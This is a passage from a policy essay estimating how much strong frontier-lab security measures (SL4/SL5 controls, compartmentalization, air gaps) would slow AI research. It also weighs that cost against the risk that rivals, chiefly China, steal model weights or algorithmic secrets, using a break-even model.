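Most of the extra time comes from testing and signing code. If the lab could do that in an hour, the total would fall from six days to about two and a half. If the researcher needed only the small model, the work would take ten hours, compared with just over eight today. The researcher can also do other work while waiting, so the lab would lose less working time than the full delay. But the example leaves out the weeks or months of vetting before a new employee can start, and a flagged problem set could add days.

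### Why protecting ideas restricts people more

Nearly all the measures that slow this researcher are meant to protect a large file, the model weights. A bandwidth cap doesn't protect an algorithmic secret that the researcher can remember, so a lab that wants to keep such a secret has to control who learns it, whom they talk to and where they do their work.

In a RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways an attacker could obtain algorithmic secrets, 38 of which also applied to weights. Most of the other six involve watching or talking to people, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing out an employee in conversation, or approaching a former employee. RAND's earlier standard for weights could rule out many attacks at SL2 by keeping the weights off laptops. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought it might be impossible to isolate ideas so completely.

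One framework has five levels for protecting secrets, matched to the same attackers as SL1 to SL5. The first two cause little disruption, and staff begin to notice the restrictions at the third. At the fourth, employees may work remotely only from approved fixed locations. They must report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel, submit publications for review and go through a check when they leave a secure workspace. They also can't use AI coding assistants that run outside the lab's own systems. At the fifth level, employees can't work remotely on protected ideas at all, and the measures include living quarters on site. The lab makes no exceptions, even when its systems are down.

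The central principle of these levels is compartmentalization, which gives employees only the information they need for their own tasks. At the fifth level, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered this particularly hard for AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas. Someone improving the training data may need to know what another team has changed in the model's architecture. Two teams may also waste months on the same failed idea because neither can tell the other about it. An AI assistant that can read all of a lab's code may reveal one team's secrets to another, so the lab would have to give each compartment its own assistant with access to less information.

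Thiergart, who led the drafting of a standard for SL5, said in her talk that the extreme compartmentalization typical of US government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much to be workable. But according to RAND's study, protecting ideas at SL5 requires something close to that. The two positions are compatible if a lab secures its ideas at a lower level than its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a lab that holds its weights at SL4 and its ideas at SL2.

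These findings draw on 20 experts, who generally agreed that security was needed and that strong security would be very disruptive. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the disruption for a particular organisation. Specialists in conventional cybersecurity doubted some of the physical measures, such as soundproofing and shielded rooms, which those with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought essential. Only one of the 20 was listed as an expert in AI research, so the group knew much more about stopping spies than about how researchers would work under the rules.

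## How large would the slowdown be?

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much SL4 or SL5 would slow AI research. Aschenbrenner's 10% was an illustration, and *AI 2027* describes its slowdowns only in words. People who have built security for the labs have also given no numbers, though most of their descriptions suggest a large slowdown. Anthropic has begun tests that could produce a number but has not released one.

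### Judgements without numbers

Jeffrey Ladish, who helped build Anthropic's information security team, said in a 2024 interview, *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, that the controls labs need "make getting work done very difficult". He gave this as a reason labs were not on track to secure their weights. He also described the burden as annoyance, but a control can annoy researchers a great deal while taking only a few minutes of their day.

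*The Checklist* (2024), a personal essay by the head of a safety research group at Anthropic, described ASL-4 security as roughly the most the company could adopt without "heavily interfering" with its research and deployment. At the time, ASL-4 security meant stopping all but the most sophisticated state attacks, which is close to RAND's SL4. If the essay was right, SL4 would be manageable for a lab, but SL5 would significantly disrupt its work.

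Google puts the jump slightly lower. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends SL4 for a model that can do the work of any of the company's AI research teams, even though such security "may have substantial innovation costs". For a model that only accelerates AI research, it recommends SL3 and cites the effect on innovation as a reason not to go higher. For models that greatly help cyberattackers, it stops at SL2 with some additions, partly for the same reason. Google therefore seems to expect a noticeable slowdown somewhere above SL2 and possibly a substantial one at SL4. An earlier version from Google DeepMind (2024) warned that stronger protections might slow innovation, but two years later the company had still not put a number on the slowdown. Google also has a reason to overestimate the slowdown, since its own research would be affected.

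Thiergart has less reason to exaggerate, because she leads an effort to make SL5 possible. She rejected the compartmentalization typical of US classified programmes, citing "prohibitive productivity costs", but described no measurements. Her remark was only about that way of organising people, so it is not an estimate of how much the SL5 standard her group later drafted would slow research.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, made a similar concession in May 2025 while criticising Anthropic for lowering its ASL-3 requirements shortly before they took effect. He granted that security is "legitimately hard and can be costly in research efficiency", but did not estimate how much efficiency would be lost.

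| Source | What it covers | Judgement | Basis | One lab or all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Extreme measures | 10% slower | Illustration | Compares both |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Closing most external connections | Relatively low penalty | Scenario writers' judgement | One lab |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | Strong protection of secrets | Very disruptive | 20 experts, one of them in AI research | Any lab |
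| Filan (interview with Ladish) | Controls needed to secure weights | Work becomes very difficult | Experience at Anthropic | Labs in general |
| *The Checklist* | ASL-4 | About the limit before heavy interference | Author's view, informed by colleagues | One lab |
| Thiergart | Compartmentalization as in US classified programmes | Prohibitive | Contact with companies | US industry |
| Greenblatt | Security in general | Can be costly | Outside researcher's opinion | One lab |
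| Google | SL4 | May be substantial | Company's judgement | Whole field |

These words are hard to turn into a range. "Very difficult" could mean that researchers get 10% less done, or 50% less. The speakers also meant different things by security, and several were thinking about a single lab.

A mandate could change how much security slows each lab, as well as how the labs compete. Ladish shared Thiergart's doubt that top researchers would move to a secure site in the desert. If only one lab required this move, it might lose them to a rival. If every American lab had the same rule, a researcher who wanted to avoid it would have to leave the frontier companies or the country, so fewer would probably go. Suppliers would also have more reason to build tools that work without an internet connection. But labs learn from one another through publications, gossip and hiring, and they would learn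 less if they all became more secretive.

### Labs that have tightened security

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, which took effect in May 2025, include a limit on how quickly data can leave the company's systems. The bandwidth cap in the draft SL5 standard uses the same basic idea. When Anthropic introduced the limit, it reported that staff had to find out how data was leaving, which had the side benefit of helping them detect and respond to intrusions. It gave no figure for lost research time. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, the February 2026 announcement of its revised policy, Anthropic judged that ASL-3 had been feasible to implement.

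This is modest evidence that a lab can reach roughly today's level of security without a crippling slowdown. It doesn't show how much faster Anthropic would have moved without the protections. It also doesn't extend to SL5, because the most disruptive rules, such as the air gap and the ban on interactive work near the weights, apply only above ASL-3.

Anthropic has come closer than any other lab, at least in public, to measuring how much those rules would slow research. *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of Anthropic's safety roadmap, describes a February 2026 idea for a "mock secure research environment". The company would reproduce its main research work at very small scale under extreme security, with isolated networks, limited remote connections and physical controls, and find out how productivity changed. It planned to finish a first phase, an inventory of components with rough costs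 and timelines, by mid-May.

In May it postponed that phase to September and moved the staff to more immediate security improvements. It said early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive. That doubt was about whether the company could build such networks in time, which leaves open whether a lab would find them tolerable to work in.

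By October, Anthropic had built a prototype. It wrote that most of the effort had gone into environments where it runs workloads "to test what productivity cost they'll incur". It planned to deploy systems for running models in isolation soon, and had begun putting some of the controls into regular use. This sounds more hopeful than the comments in May. But running a finished model in isolation is much easier than doing research that way, because a finished model doesn't need new code from the internet or debugging by hand.

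Even if Anthropic published its results, they would leave out part of the slowdown. The company gave physical security a low priority in the prototype, so the tests would not measure the effects of entry checks, windowless rooms and having to come in at night. If the workloads are mainly computing jobs, the tests would also not measure the effect of two teams being unable to talk to each other.

OpenAI's experience is more direct evidence about communication between teams. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had divided sensitive projects into "tents" and that staff could discuss a project only with others in the same tent. One person close to the company described access in the early days as all or nothing, which suggests that the restrictions made work harder. The newspaper gave no estimate of the time lost.

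OpenAI had used this secrecy while developing o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Greenblatt later wrote, citing a source he considered credible, that OpenAI had held the improvements behind o1 for some time before release and that the secrecy had worked surprisingly well. OpenAI's employees believed competitors had worked out the method, but they had not. A lab can evidently compartmentalize one major project and still release it before anyone else. Outsiders can't tell whether openness would have produced o1 three months sooner, and keeping a few projects secret in an otherwise open company is much less of a burden than the strictest compartments in RAND's framework.

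### What the historical comparisons can support

People often compare a secured AI lab with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Its military head, General Leslie Groves, wanted each worker to know only what the job required. But Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, insisted on a regular colloquium where scientists from different divisions discussed the whole problem. The laboratory opened in 1943 and tested a bomb in July 1945. So a project under heavy security can move very fast, but the scientists at the centre of this one were exempt from some of the strictest rules. The exemption also weakened security, since the physicist Klaus Fuchs was passing what he learned to the Soviet Union.

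The physicist Richard Feynman recalled a group of young soldiers at Los Alamos who ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the calculations were for. They finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them about the bomb, they began improving the methods themselves and working nights, and they finished nine problems in three months, a ninefold increase in speed.

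This number doesn't isolate the effect of compartmentalization, because Feynman had just taken over the group and the group had also found a way to run several problems through the machines at once. It also comes from his memory, and he told the story because it was extraordinary. The story does support the idea that people who know what their work is for can notice better ways to do it. AI researchers would probably lose some of this benefit in strict compartments, but they would hardly know as little as the soldiers did. Los Alamos staff also lived on an isolated site in wartime and, unlike AI researchers, couldn't leave for a better-paid job at a competitor.

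The 1999 crackdown at US nuclear weapons laboratories is more like a lab tightening its security in a hurry. After allegations that China had obtained American warhead designs, the Energy Department suspended work on classified computers at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, and then expanded lie-detector tests. The episode is better known for damaging morale than for any measured loss of research. Five years later, Los Alamos halted nearly all its work over safety failures and classified disks that seemed to have gone missing. Official estimates of the cost ranged from about $120 million to about $370 million, partly because the laboratory had not tracked what its staff did during the halt. The effect of researchers working at 80% of their usual speed would be even harder to estimate.

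Security requirements probably burden weapons laboratories less than they would burden AI companies. Most of the laboratories' technical staff are citizens who already hold clearances and chose classified work. Weapons designs also change over years, while an AI lab may change its training methods every few weeks, so a delay of a few days takes up a larger share of the AI lab's cycle.

The data on clearance times are firmer. In 2024 the fastest 90% of US top-secret clearances took about eight months from start to finish, and the wait was well over a year when the backlog was at its worst in the late 2010s. With an eight-month wait, a laboratory of constant size that replaces 15% of its staff each year would have about 10% of its people waiting at any time. An AI company whose staff grows by 50% a year would have nearly a quarter waiting. Provisional access would help, as would hiring people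 who already have clearances, but few AI researchers have them.

None of these cases gives a percentage that could be applied to a frontier lab, but they suggest that the burden depends heavily on which researchers the rules exempt, how suddenly the rules take effect and how fast the organisation is growing.

### Why lost working time is not lost progress

If researchers under SL5 got 30% less done, their lab's progress would not necessarily fall by 30%, because it also depends on chips and increasingly on AI labour.

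The current version of Anthropic's scaling policy defines doubling the rate of progress as achieving two years' worth of progress in one year, and distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity. In its example, a lab triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, which together are worth a ninefold increase in computing power. At twice that rate, the lab would fit two ninefold increases into one year, for an 81-fold increase.

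A lab whose progress slows by 10% takes about 13 months and ten days to make what was a year's progress at its earlier rate. In Anthropic's example, algorithms and computing power contribute equally to progress. If security slowed algorithmic progress by 20% but did not affect growth in computing power, overall progress would slow by 10%.

Algorithmic progress in turn depends on experiments, which need chips. If a lab's chips are always busy and good experiments are queued, slowing researchers down may only shorten the queue, leaving the number of experiments run unchanged. Researchers would still have less time to choose between experiments and would learn from each result later. The loss is much larger if chips sit idle while researchers wait for signatures.

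Economists often represent this kind of situation with a simple formula:

rate of progress = (research labour)^a × (computing power)^(1 − a)

The exponent a, between 0 and 1, measures how much progress depends on labour. If a is 1, chips don't matter and a 30% loss of labour slows progress by 30%. If a is 0.5, the same loss slows progress by about 16%, because the square root of 0.7 is about 0.84.

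| Exponent on labour (illustrative) | Slowdown if labour falls 10% | If labour falls 30% | If labour falls 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3% | 9% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 16% | 29% |
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 50% |

Nobody knows the right exponent, and it probably changes over time. Ladish thought in 2024 that GPT-4's competitors had had enough computing power to match it for some time, and that the engineering had delayed them. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* asked AI researchers what would hold a project back if its research labour became far more productive, with computing power among the main limits it asked about. The formula may also understate the slowdown, since it assumes that a lab can always make up for less of one input with more of the other.

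Security can also reduce computing power. If a lab lost the use of 10% of its chips, an exponent of 0.5 would imply a 5% slowdown even if researchers lost no time. Adding a 30% loss of labour would bring the slowdown to about 21%. A rule that kept a lab from training one model across several sites could therefore matter more than many small inconveniences for researchers.

The slowdown would be smaller if AI did much of the research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as increasingly integral to research at the leading companies. If AI did 80% of a lab's research labour and security didn't affect that part, a 30% loss among human staff would reduce total labour by only 6%. With an exponent of 0.5, progress would slow by 3%. The same reasoning underlies *AI 2027*'s judgement that losing staff is only somewhat damaging, and Dean's forecast that automation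 would let a lab keep its secrets from most of its employees.

But some controls also slow AI labour, and they may slow it more than human labour. If code must wait one eight-hour working day for tests and a signature, a researcher who needs a day to write each version takes two days per attempt instead of one. An AI that writes each version in ten minutes takes a day and ten minutes, which is 49 times as long as before. The lab could run many AIs side by side to keep its chips busy, but that wouldn't speed up work in which each attempt depends on the result of the previous one.

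Automation therefore means that losing people slows research less, while making people or AI systems wait slows it more. By 2027, an estimate based on how researchers worked in 2024 would probably be too high for vetting and compartments. It would probably be too low for couriered drives and for manual approvals, unless the lab automated the approvals too.

### How a lab could measure it

A lab could estimate the slowdown with a randomised trial. It would randomly assign ordinary research tasks, such as reproducing a known improvement in training or finding the cause of a failed run, to either the normal environment or a secure one like Anthropic's prototype. Teams in both environments would have the same chips and AI models. After some weeks the teams would swap environments, so that a strong team didn't make one environment look better than it was.

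The lab would mainly measure how long each team took to reach a fixed standard, as judged by reviewers who didn't know which environment the team had used. It would also record how long the chips sat idle and how long people and AI agents waited for each kind of approval. It should not rely on staff estimates of lost time, because even experienced programmers can misjudge whether a new tool has made them faster or slower. The lab should analyze the first few weeks separately, since people are slow in any unfamiliar system.

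A lab could fairly easily find out whether security was crippling its research, but detecting Aschenbrenner's 10% slowdown would take a much larger trial. If task times typically vary by about half their average, then by the usual statistical rule of thumb, a lab would need about 45 tasks in each environment for a good chance of detecting a 30% slowdown, and about 400 in each to detect one of 10%. Having each team work in both environments would reduce those numbers somewhat.

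The trial should test the controls separately as well as together. The secure group might work behind an air gap for one month, add signed code the next, and then add two-person approval. If most of the delay came from signatures, the lab could focus on making signing faster. Some teams should rely heavily on AI agents and others much less, to show whether the slowdown grows or shrinks with automation.

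A short trial could miss the main loss from compartmentalization, which may be an idea that one team never hears about. In a lab of several hundred people, that loss could take a year to show up. A trial with volunteers would also miss the researchers who would rather resign. The lab could estimate these costs from past events and structured interviews. Anthropic's 18-day suspension of two of its models in June 2026, which also cut off its foreign employees, might offer one comparison. The company could check whether projects that depended on those employees fell behind the others. That would measure the loss of two models rather than the loss of the people, but it would use records of real work.

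Forethought's method would adapt well to the interviews. Its interviewers asked first about a specific project and then about AI progress as a whole, including how quickly three, ten and thirty years' worth of progress at the recent pace would happen in their scenario. Interviewers here could ask researchers who had worked in the secure environment how much longer three years' worth of progress would take there. Asking about the project and the whole field separately would help researchers avoid assuming that losing an afternoon of work delays AI progress by an afternoon.

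Labs may not want to publish details of their defences, but an attacker would learn little from the overall percentage slowdown. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access than outsiders usually get. They could check the trial and publish that figure without describing the controls.

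## How much slowdown is worth accepting to prevent theft?

Nobody has measured how much strong security slows a lab, but we can calculate how large the slowdown would have to be to reduce the lab's lead more than theft would. The calculation depends on what a thief gains, which varies greatly with the model and the thief.

### What stolen weights are worth to a rival

Sella Nevo, whose team at RAND wrote the 2024 report on weight security, said in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that a theft might advance the attacker by years. That could be true of a country with no frontier lab, but a Chinese lab already close to the leader would gain only the months it is behind.

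Stolen weights are also easier to use than most stolen technology. Ladish (2024) gave the example of the F-35 fighter in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the plane's intellectual property alone, and China stole many of the plans and built a similar aircraft. China still had to manufacture its planes, whereas stolen weights are ready to run on suitable chips.

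The case for security is strongest for a model that can automate AI research. The leader will soon replace most stolen models, but a thief can use an automated researcher to help build its successor. Suppose the leader's AI doubles the speed of its research, while the rival's weaker AI speeds up the rival's by 50%. Each month, the leader pulls ahead by half a month of progress, measured at the pace of research without AI. If the rival steals the better model and has enough chips to use it fully, both now do research at double speed. The leader has lost its existing lead and the advantage that was making it grow.

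Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by stealing weights, copying secrets or distilling models. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, adds that the loss would come at the worst time, because a lab that had just built an automated researcher would want to use some of its lead to make the next model safe, and a theft would leave it with no lead to use.

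Harjas cites a July 2026 break-in at OpenAI, in which Hacktron, a security startup without a state's resources, took over two employee accounts and reached internal code. The break-in is stronger evidence that algorithmic secrets are vulnerable than that weights are, because labs can guard weights more closely.

### Chips and the age of the model

A thief needs chips to run a stolen model. A ten-terabyte model would fill the memory of 125 chips with 80 gigabytes each. China has many times that number, so it could run such a model, but not as many copies as the United States could. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times China's computing power for AI. In *America and China*, a November 2026 essay in Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang puts the ratio at about seven.

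The difference matters most for automated research, where more chips mean more AI researchers and more experiments. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable AI. On those figures, a Chinese lab that caught up by stealing an automated researcher would make as much progress in the next 12 months as the American lab would make in 6.3. The American lab would then be 5.7 months ahead again, provided nobody stole its newer models.

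This is a good reason to doubt that one theft would end the American lead permanently. But in the year after the theft, the leader would have little or no room to slow down for safety. The lead would also recover more slowly if China pooled its labs' chips while American labs stayed separate, an objection Parrack considers. If pooling reduced the American lab's computing advantage to two to one, the same square-root relationship would give it a lead of only about 3.5 months after a year.

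A stolen model also falls behind as the leading developer releases better ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a stolen frontier model would be about seven points behind the best model after six months.

If the thief started six months behind and used the stolen model only as a product, without learning anything from it, the thief's own models would match the stolen one after six months. During that time the gap would grow from zero back to six months, averaging three, so the theft would halve the lead on average for half a year and not reduce it afterwards. A thief who used the model to speed up research, or who also took algorithmic secrets, would keep more of the gain.

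### What leaks without a theft

A rival can also get some of a model's ability as a customer, by training its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into industry (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to Chinese teams because they pay for a difficult answer once and can then reuse it.

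Distillation copies selected skills, and a developer using it still needs computing power to train and run the new model. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

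American labs' recent attempts to block distillation offer some evidence that Chinese labs were getting something useful from it. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Z.AI missed its November date for releasing GLM-5.5, a flagship model with about three trillion parameters (another word for weights). A person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. This is one anonymous account of one late model, and AI models are often late for other reasons.

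Protecting the weights doesn't prevent distillation, but a lab can limit it by restricting suspicious customers or keeping a model off the market. Weight security protects a larger share of a model's value while the lab uses it only internally, because outsiders can't collect its answers and a rival that wants its abilities has to steal it or build its own model. Anthropic's employees, for example, had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement on 7 April.

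Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also limit what a theft is worth. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them have been an average of four months behind the best closed models on the ECI. If that continues, a group that steals a frontier model will have only about four months before a comparable model is free. The gap varies by subject, though. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was significantly worse at cyberattack tasks than the newest frontier models. (UK AISI and CAISI are the British and American governments' AI testing bodies.) A thief who wanted a model for hacking might therefore keep an advantage for longer than four months.

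Algorithmic secrets leak too. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) count espionage and returning employees among the American contributions to Chinese AI, along with distillation and smuggled chips. They separate these from what China achieves with its own chips, talent and data.

The American lead that analysts measure already reflects all past distillation, hiring and espionage, so subtracting these leaks from it when judging whether security is worthwhile would count them twice. Leaks matter because they affect how much more of the lead a theft would take away, and how much a rival could still get after a lab had secured its weights.

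### How long is the American lead?

Most estimates from 2026 put Chinese models between four and nine months behind leading American ones. CAISI judged in May that DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind. It used nine benchmarks, including two whose questions developers could not have trained on. According to NDTV, Britain's AI Security Institute found that Chinese open-weight models matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, put the gap at about six months in The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

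Some estimates are much lower. After Kimi K3 came out in July, Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* put the gap at a couple of weeks. It quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, whose report was titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". The choice of test explains much of the disagreement. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the analyst scaling01 (2026), found Kimi K3 less than two months behind on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. Kimi K3 was about five months behind on the ECI, which accounts for each benchmark's difficulty.

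A gap in scores can be even more misleading. The Next Web (2026) reported from Stanford's AI Index that the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. But Arena's ratings, like those in chess, have no natural zero, so a percentage difference means little. The gap between the two models was 39 points, which implies that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. To convert that gap into months of lead, we would need to know how quickly the ratings rise.

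| Source | Comparison | Estimated lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models on the ECI since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4, May 2026 | About 8 months |
| NDTV | Chinese open-weight models, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on the ECI, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
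| Flanders-China | Kimi K3, July 2026 | A couple of weeks |
| The Harvard Crimson | Sullivan's judgement, October 2026 | About 6 months |
| Freedom Frequency | Wang's judgement, November 2026 | 6 to 9 months |

Nearly all these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. A theft saves the rival the time it would need to reach the leader's current level, which could be longer. In July, scaling01 forecast that Moonshot would not match Mythos Preview's estimated ECI score of 161 until late December, about eight and a half months after Mythos Preview was announced.

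Moonshot seems to have done it sooner. A commenter replying to Abu Baker (2026) in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* noted that Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, scored 162. It came out six and a half months after Mythos Preview and six months after the first American model with a published score above 162. Mythos Preview's estimated score is uncertain by several points, but both comparisons suggest that six months is a reasonable central figure.

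The figures also compare released models. If American labs are holding back more advanced models than Chinese labs are, a theft would put a longer lead at risk than the figures show. The lead may also grow, because a US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times reported that Moonshot would expect the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost this access entirely.

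### The break-even slowdown

A simple model can combine these considerations. Let L be the lead in months, s the slowdown as a fraction, and T the number of months the slowdown lasts. Let p be the chance of a theft without the added security, q the chance with it, and f the share of the lead that a theft would erase. The model assumes that the rival advances at the leader's normal pace and that any theft happens at the end of the T months.

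Without the added security, the leader still has L months' lead at the end if nobody steals the model, and L(1 − f) if somebody does. The average, weighted by the chance of each, is L(1 − pf). With security, the leader falls back by s months every month, so its lead before any theft is L − sT. Allowing for the smaller chance of theft, the expected lead is (L − sT)(1 − qf). Security increases the expected lead if the second amount is larger than the first, which is true when:

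s < fL(p − q) / [T(1 − qf)]

Suppose security slows research for 12 months and reduces the chance of theft from 50% to 5%. If the lead is six months and a theft would erase half of it, the expected lead without security is 4.5 months. A 10% slowdown would be worth accepting because it would leave an expected lead of about 4.7 months, but a 20% slowdown would leave only 3.5. The largest slowdown worth accepting is about 11.5%, or about 24% if a theft would erase the whole lead.

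| Lead | Limit if a theft erases half the lead | Limit if a theft erases all of it | Limit if a complete theft is otherwise certain and security is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4% | 8% | 17% |
| 4 months | 8% | 16% | 33% |
| 6 months | 11.5% | 24% | 50% |
| 8 months | 15% | 32% | 67% |

A shorter lead justifies a smaller slowdown. A 10% slowdown loses 1.2 months of progress over a year whatever the lead, but a thief can take less when the lead is shorter. People who think China is only weeks behind, and who care only about staying ahead of it, therefore have good reason to resist security that slows research much. Those who think the lead is six months or more should be willing to give up considerably more speed.

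The last column matches Aschenbrenner's comparison between working at 90% speed with the secrets kept and at full speed with everything stolen. Here p and f are 1 and q is 0, so the limit is L/T. A 10% slowdown would then be worthwhile for any lead longer than 1.2 months. His conclusion also holds for a six-month lead under the less favourable assumptions in the second column, but only narrowly.

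The chances of theft are the weakest inputs. Nevo gave an example of how quickly insider risk adds up. Suppose 50 people can copy the weights, and each has a 98% chance of not doing so. If they act independently, the chance that none of them will is about 36%, which implies a 64% risk of a leak. With Dean's starting betrayal rate of 0.5%, the risk would be 22%. Outside attackers would add to either figure. If p were only 10% and q were 1%, the limit for a six-month lead would be about 2% with half the lead at stake and 4.5% with all of it.

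Security may also work less well than the example assumes. A lab that barely met Dean's standard, a 95% chance of holding out for two months, would face about a 26% chance of at least one theft over a year. If q is 26% and half of a six-month lead is at stake, the limit falls from 11.5% to just under 7%. But a state that attacked so persistently would probably have more than a 50% chance of success against weaker security, which would raise the limit again.

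The length of the slowdown matters because security slows research every month, whereas a theft has to succeed only once. If the yearly chances of theft stay at 50% and 5% but the slowdown lasts two years, the limit with half of a six-month lead at stake falls from 11.5% to about 8.6%. In the one-year example, the limit means the leader should give up no more than about 1.4 months of lead. A lab could lose that time through a mild slowdown all year or a severe one over a few weeks, and the severe one would make sense if most of the risk fell in those weeks.

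The formula also applies to individual measures, and a package can pass the test even though part of it fails. Suppose a bandwidth cap alone would cut the chance of theft from 50% to 25% and slow research by 2%. Adding stricter rules would cut the chance to 5% but bring the total slowdown to 11%. If theft would erase half of a six-month lead, the full package leaves an expected lead of about 4.6 months, slightly better than the 4.5 months without any added security. The cap alone leaves about 5.0 months. The stricter rules would be worth adding only if they slowed research by less than about 5% on top of the cap's 2%.

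It is hard to judge how these limits compare with the real slowdown. Ladish guessed in his talk that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. If that meant a third less computing power, and progress varied with the square root of computing power, research would slow by about 18%. That would be acceptable to protect all of a six-month lead, but too much to protect half of it. On these numbers, SL5 would be hard to justify for a model that is only a good product, but much easier for one that can automate AI research.

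The assumption about the rival's pace probably overstates the harm of slowing down for security. As tilmanr and Schaeffer point out, the effect of an American slowdown depends on how it changes the gap. If some of China's progress comes from copying American models, a slower leader gives it less to copy. If 30% of any slowdown passed through to Chinese labs in this way, the leader would lose only 70% as much of its lead, and the 11.5% limit would rise to about 16%.

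### What the calculation leaves out

A stolen model may also speed up the thief's later research. If it made that research 20% faster for six months, the thief would gain another 1.2 months, or a fifth of a six-month lead. If the theft had already erased half the lead, f would then be 0.7 and the limit about 16%. In principle f could be greater than 1, meaning the thief would overtake the leader. That is most likely if the thief has plenty of chips and the stolen model is an automated researcher.

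The formula also covers only one theft. An attacker who gets in once may keep their access, or know how to get in again when the next model is ready. Two thefts that each erased half of the remaining lead would together erase three-quarters of the original lead, and the limit would be about 17.5%. The same attacker might also damage a training run or tamper with a model so that it misbehaved later. Many controls that prevent theft would make such sabotage harder too, but the formula leaves out this benefit.

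Thieves other than China are also a concern. Nevo said he was most worried about someone using a stolen model to do something terrible, and for that purpose it makes little difference whether the company has a better model a few months later. The lab's own safeguards would offer little protection. Ladish said his research group was able to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars because it had the weights. He also expected that anyone reckless enough to steal a powerful model would use it carelessly. These dangers would justify some slowdown even if the United States had no lead over China. Preventing theft would help less wherever open-weight models were about to reach the same dangerous abilities.

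The formula treats each month of lead as equally valuable, which is doubtful if the purpose of the lead is to give developers time for safety work. Suppose that work needed four months, and a theft would cut the lead from six months to three. The added security would raise the leader's chance of keeping enough time from 50% to 95%, as long as the slowdown was no more than about 17%. If the work needed five months, the limit would be about 8%. If it needed only two, the leader would have enough time even after a theft, so the added security would provide no benefit on this measure.

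## Would a security mandate hand China an advantage?

The break-even calculation compared one leading lab with one rival. A security mandate would slow several American labs, while Chinese labs could continue without slowing down. Opponents of AI regulation often point to that contrast, but most of the rules they have criticized were not aimed at preventing theft.

### What companies and officials have opposed

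US Vice President JD Vance made the general objection at a summit in Paris in February 2025, saying that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" and warning that excessive regulation could kill the industry. But in the same speech he promised to protect American AI and chips from theft, so his remarks are weak evidence that he opposes security rules.

AI companies objected to similar kinds of regulation that spring. In March, OpenAI complained of "layers of laws and bureaucracy" in its submission for the White House's AI Action Plan. It mainly wanted relief from state laws, which it thought could weaken America's lead, and it proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government on national security. In May, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies released powerful models would be "disastrous".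 Neither statement was about protecting weights.

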